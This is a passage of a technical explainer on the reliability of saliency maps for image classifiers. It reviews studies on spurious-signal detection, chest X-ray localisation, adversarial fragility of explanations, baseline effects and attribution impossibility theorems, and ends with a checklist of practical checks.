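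Any map that shows only locations can fail to reveal a wrong label. A network that has memorised the label "bird" for a photograph of a dog may still respond to the dog, so its map can be accurate without showing the error. Adebayo and colleagues point out that testers may have relied on the predictions because they could recognise dogs themselves. People might use the maps more on a task they know nothing about.

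### When nobody knows what to look for

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted three misleading signals (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each signal appeared only in images of one class. To check whether a network relied on a signal, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of these predictions switched to the signal's class, and normal if fewer than 10% did.

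They then measured the similarity of the maps with SSIM. These are some of their results for the tag:

| Comparison | Hand X-rays: plain gradient | Hand X-rays: guided backpropagation | Dogs: plain gradient | Dogs: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map and a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Normal network's map and a mask of the tag | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
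| Faulty and normal networks' maps, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not a network relied on it. On the dog photographs, the normal network's plain gradient matched the tag slightly better than the faulty network's did. A bright tag in a map is therefore weak evidence of a fault. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

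The last row shows the case of a user who doesn't know about the tag and has no images that contain it. The guided backpropagation maps of the two networks are quite similar, so they give the user little warning. The plain gradient maps differ more, but the difference could be ordinary variation between two training runs.

SSIM also makes these scores hard to interpret. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) found in a simple test that random maps scored 0.965 against the correct answer, close to a perfect map's score of 1. They proposed training a classifier to judge from one map whether the network behind it is faulty. For each of three planted signals, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on drawings of simple shapes, and kept 30 of each for testing.

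The classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for random noise, where guessing would give 50%. It did even better on images from the affected class that didn't contain the signal, at 84%, 90% and 86%. The maps therefore contain information about hidden faults that people may not be able to see. But the classifier learned from 70 networks with the same known fault, and someone checking a single network for unknown faults has no such examples.

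Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study in which 200 people again rated a dog-breed classifier. Only some knew that the network might rely on a misleading signal. With SmoothGrad, the median rating for a faulty network was 3 whether or not people knew this, compared with 4 for people who saw only the predictions. SmoothGrad seems to have made people more cautious, but not cautious enough to reject the network.

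Only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. These people knew about the possible signal and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined in advance.

### Locating disease on X-rays

Doctors often see saliency maps as a guide to where the disease is. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays with the diseased areas already marked. Their score, which is 1 for a perfect map, combines precision (the share of highlighted pixels inside the diseased area) and recall (the share of the diseased area that the map highlights).

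| Source of the map | Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method, a smoothed version of integrated gradients | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average position of the disease in other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method, XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over whole regions of the image, was the only method that clearly located disease better than simply using the disease's average position. That average is the same for every patient, so it contains no information about the individual X-ray. On the pneumonia images, SmoothGrad maps located the disease better when the network had random weights than after training. Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to locate disease if that is the aim.

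They also trained two networks of the same design separately and compared their maps. For pneumothorax, the SSIM between the two SmoothGrad maps averaged only 0.18. The tag's SSIM of 0.37 in the earlier table is not evidence of a fault, since maps from two normal networks can be even less similar.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists marked ten conditions on chest X-rays to provide the correct answers, and three others marked the same images as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM did best overall of the seven methods, but its overlap with the correct areas was on average 26.6% lower than the benchmark radiologists'.

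The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM did worst on small areas, complex shapes and conditions that appeared in several places. But it overlapped better than the radiologists did on two conditions, by 56.1% for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

Good predictions don't guarantee a good map. The networks in this study were very good at detecting support devices, such as tubes, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. The results were worse on 3D scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps and found that 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan and none marked the core of the lesion.

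A map that misses the disease may still be faithful to the network. A network might recognise a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it, in which case a good map should highlight the tube. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network or the saliency method is at fault. In either case, a doctor shouldn't treat the highlighted area as an outline of the disease.

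Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, review more than 100 studies of AI for tissue images. They argue that explanations are not always necessary but can contribute strongly to trust, and that the choice of method should depend on the clinical question. They also cite a panel of 37 experts that classed performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers but explainability only as recommended.

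The review warns that gradient maps are sensitive to differences between scanners and tissue stains. It also calls the gradient "correlational rather than causal", which is too strong. The gradient gives the exact effect that a tiny change in a pixel has on the model's score, although it can't show what caused the disease. The review's example of a causal test is to cover the highlighted area and check whether the prediction gets weaker.

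### Invisible changes that alter the map

A map can change a lot even when the image and the prediction barely change. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for image alterations too small for a person to notice that changed the map as much as possible while keeping the predicted label. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, and found alterations that moved the highlighted area dramatically for all three methods.

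Suppose the class score is 100 times the brighter of two pixels, a and b. Swapping values of 0.50 and 0.49 leaves the score at 50, but moves all the importance from one pixel to the other:

| Method | Map at (0.50, 0.49) | Map at (0.49, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (100, 0) | (0, 100) |
| Integrated gradients from zero | (50, 0) | (0, 50) |
| SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 | (53, 47) | (47, 53) |

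The reason is curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the score changes as the pixels change. For a small alteration δ to an image x, a smooth score satisfies

gradient at (x + δ) ≈ gradient at x + Hδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear classifier has no curvature, so H is zero and its map never changes. A network with strong curvature in some direction is easy to attack, because a small step in that direction changes the gradient a lot. In a ReLU network, the curvature is concentrated at the points where ReLUs switch on or off. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLUs with softplus to find the alterations, which then also worked on the original network.

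Both plain gradient maps in the example are correct for their own images, but a user may think a map describes a photograph in general.

SmoothGrad is more stable than the plain gradient. In the Max-Sensitivity tests by Nishankar and colleagues, which use random alterations rather than deliberate attacks, it scored 0.24 on ResNet-50, about a third of the plain gradient's score, and 0.70 on ViT-B/16, about a quarter of the plain gradient's score.

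A newer approach guarantees that parts of a map are stable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, compute maps for many noisy copies of an image and keep the pixels that are nearly always among the most important. If a pixel is in that group for more than a share τ of the possible noisy copies, it stays there for every alteration whose total length is less than

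σ · Φ⁻¹(τ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the limit is 0.17. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour photograph, this allows each value to change by only 0.0004, or about a ninth of one brightness step. Ghorbani and colleagues show attacks with changes of up to 8 steps, which this guarantee wouldn't cover. A user can still use it to see which parts of a map don't depend on very small changes in the image.

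### A shift that the network ignores

Some maps also depend on how software encodes the pixels. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, took a classifier of handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They subtracted 1 from every value and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. If w holds a unit's weights, m is the shift and b is the old bias, the new bias is b − w·m. The unit then receives

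w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b,

the same as before, so every prediction and every gradient stays the same.

An image with one white and one black pixel, (1, 0), has the score S = 2x₁ + x₂ = 2. Subtracting 1 from each pixel changes the image to (0, −1), and the score, now computed as 2x₁ + x₂ + 3, is still 2.

| Method | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
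| Gradient × input | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated gradients from zero | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated gradients from black | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The gradient × input map changes because the method treats zero as the absence of a feature, and zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. Integrated gradients has the same problem with a baseline of zero, but not with a black baseline that shifts with the image.

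Kindermans and colleagues also added a checkered pattern to every image, and the pattern appeared in the integrated gradients maps for every baseline they tried. Adding it to the baseline too would have prevented this, because the method uses only the difference between the image and the baseline. The experiment is therefore best read as a warning to check what the baseline means. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a method is reliable, since guided backpropagation also passes.

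### What integrated gradients can't tell you

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive value for a pixel does not guarantee that brightening it would raise the score, as people often assume it does, if the method is both complete and linear. A complete method's values add up to the change in score from the baseline. Linearity, as the paper defines it, means that when the score is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, the method treats each function on its own.

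For such a sum, the two properties fix each pixel's value as its function at the image minus its function at the baseline. What happens near the image makes no difference. Here are two possible functions of one pixel with brightness 0.5, with a baseline of 0:

- f(x) = 2x
- g(x) = 6x − 8·ReLU(x − 0.25)

f and g are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image, so integrated gradients gives the pixel a value of 1 in each case. But at 0.5, f is rising with a slope of 2 and g is falling with a slope of −2, so the plain gradient distinguishes them.

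The theorem's two main conditions are that the baseline lies outside the range of pixel values the user is asking about, and that the possible networks include enough piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. When both conditions hold, any rule for judging the network's local behaviour from the map alone does no better than random guessing in the worst case. This is true whether the user wants to know if the score rises or falls, or if the network is sensitive to the pixel at all.

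The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation, because they aren't complete. It also doesn't apply if the network is known to be linear.

This is a worst-case result, so integrated gradients may still be informative about some trained networks. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments with eight standard datasets. The theorem limits what a user can infer from the map. It doesn't show that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, as Sarpong and Commey say it does, because integrated gradients satisfies both requirements.

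*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a proof checked by computer, that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it orders every pair of features). Suppose two neighbouring pixels are always equal, and one network relies on the first while an equally accurate network relies on the second. A faithful ranking must put the first pixel higher for one network and the second higher for the other, so it isn't stable. This is a problem if the map is meant to describe the task, but not if it is only meant to explain one particular network.

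### Newer and larger networks

A method that works well on one kind of network may do badly on another. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact outlines of the objects. One of their measures is the share of a map's total value that lies inside the outline, which averages 0.18 for a random map:

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | VarGrad | Grad-CAM |
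|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

Grad-CAM is the best of these methods on ViT-B/16 and the worst on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a cheaper form of attention. A simpler measure checks only whether the brightest pixel falls in a box around the object. On this measure, the rankings of methods on different networks had an average correlation of 0.35. It also scores maps too highly. Grad-CAM got a perfect score on Swin-B, although only about half of its map lay on the object.

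Larger networks don't reliably produce better maps. Cedro and Chlebus compared 11 networks with between 7 million and 303 million parameters on pet photographs and two sets of chest X-rays. In most of their statistical comparisons, a larger network's maps matched the marked areas no better than a smaller one's. Pretraining usually improved the predictions but did not consistently improve the match.

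Some networks predicted well even though their maps hardly matched the marked areas. The networks may have relied on something else in the image, but small areas are also hard for a map to match. The marked areas for pneumothorax cover only 1.4% of the image on average, so a random map would score close to zero.

### Checks for a careful user

A user who suspects a fault can run several checks before trusting a map:

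1. Test the network directly. Add the suspected tag to images that lack it, or remove it from images that have it, and count how often the prediction changes. Bilodeau and colleagues found that repeated tests of this kind can work better than complex attribution methods.
2. Compute the map on images that contain the suspected signal, for the class that it would favour, as Adebayo and colleagues advise. If possible, do the same for a network known to ignore the signal, because the tag may be bright in both maps.
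3. Add a little random noise to the image and recompute the map. Details that disappear are a poor basis for a conclusion about the photograph.
4. Train a second network with a different random seed and compare the maps, to see how much they vary without any fault.
5. Run the weight randomisation test on the upper layers, and don't use the map to explain a decision if it stays nearly the same.
6. Compare the map with the output of an edge detector and with an average map from other images. A map that is no more informative than these adds little.
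7. Record the baseline, the encoding of the pixels and whether the map keeps its signs. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting choices like these, since another user may get a different map from the same network without them.
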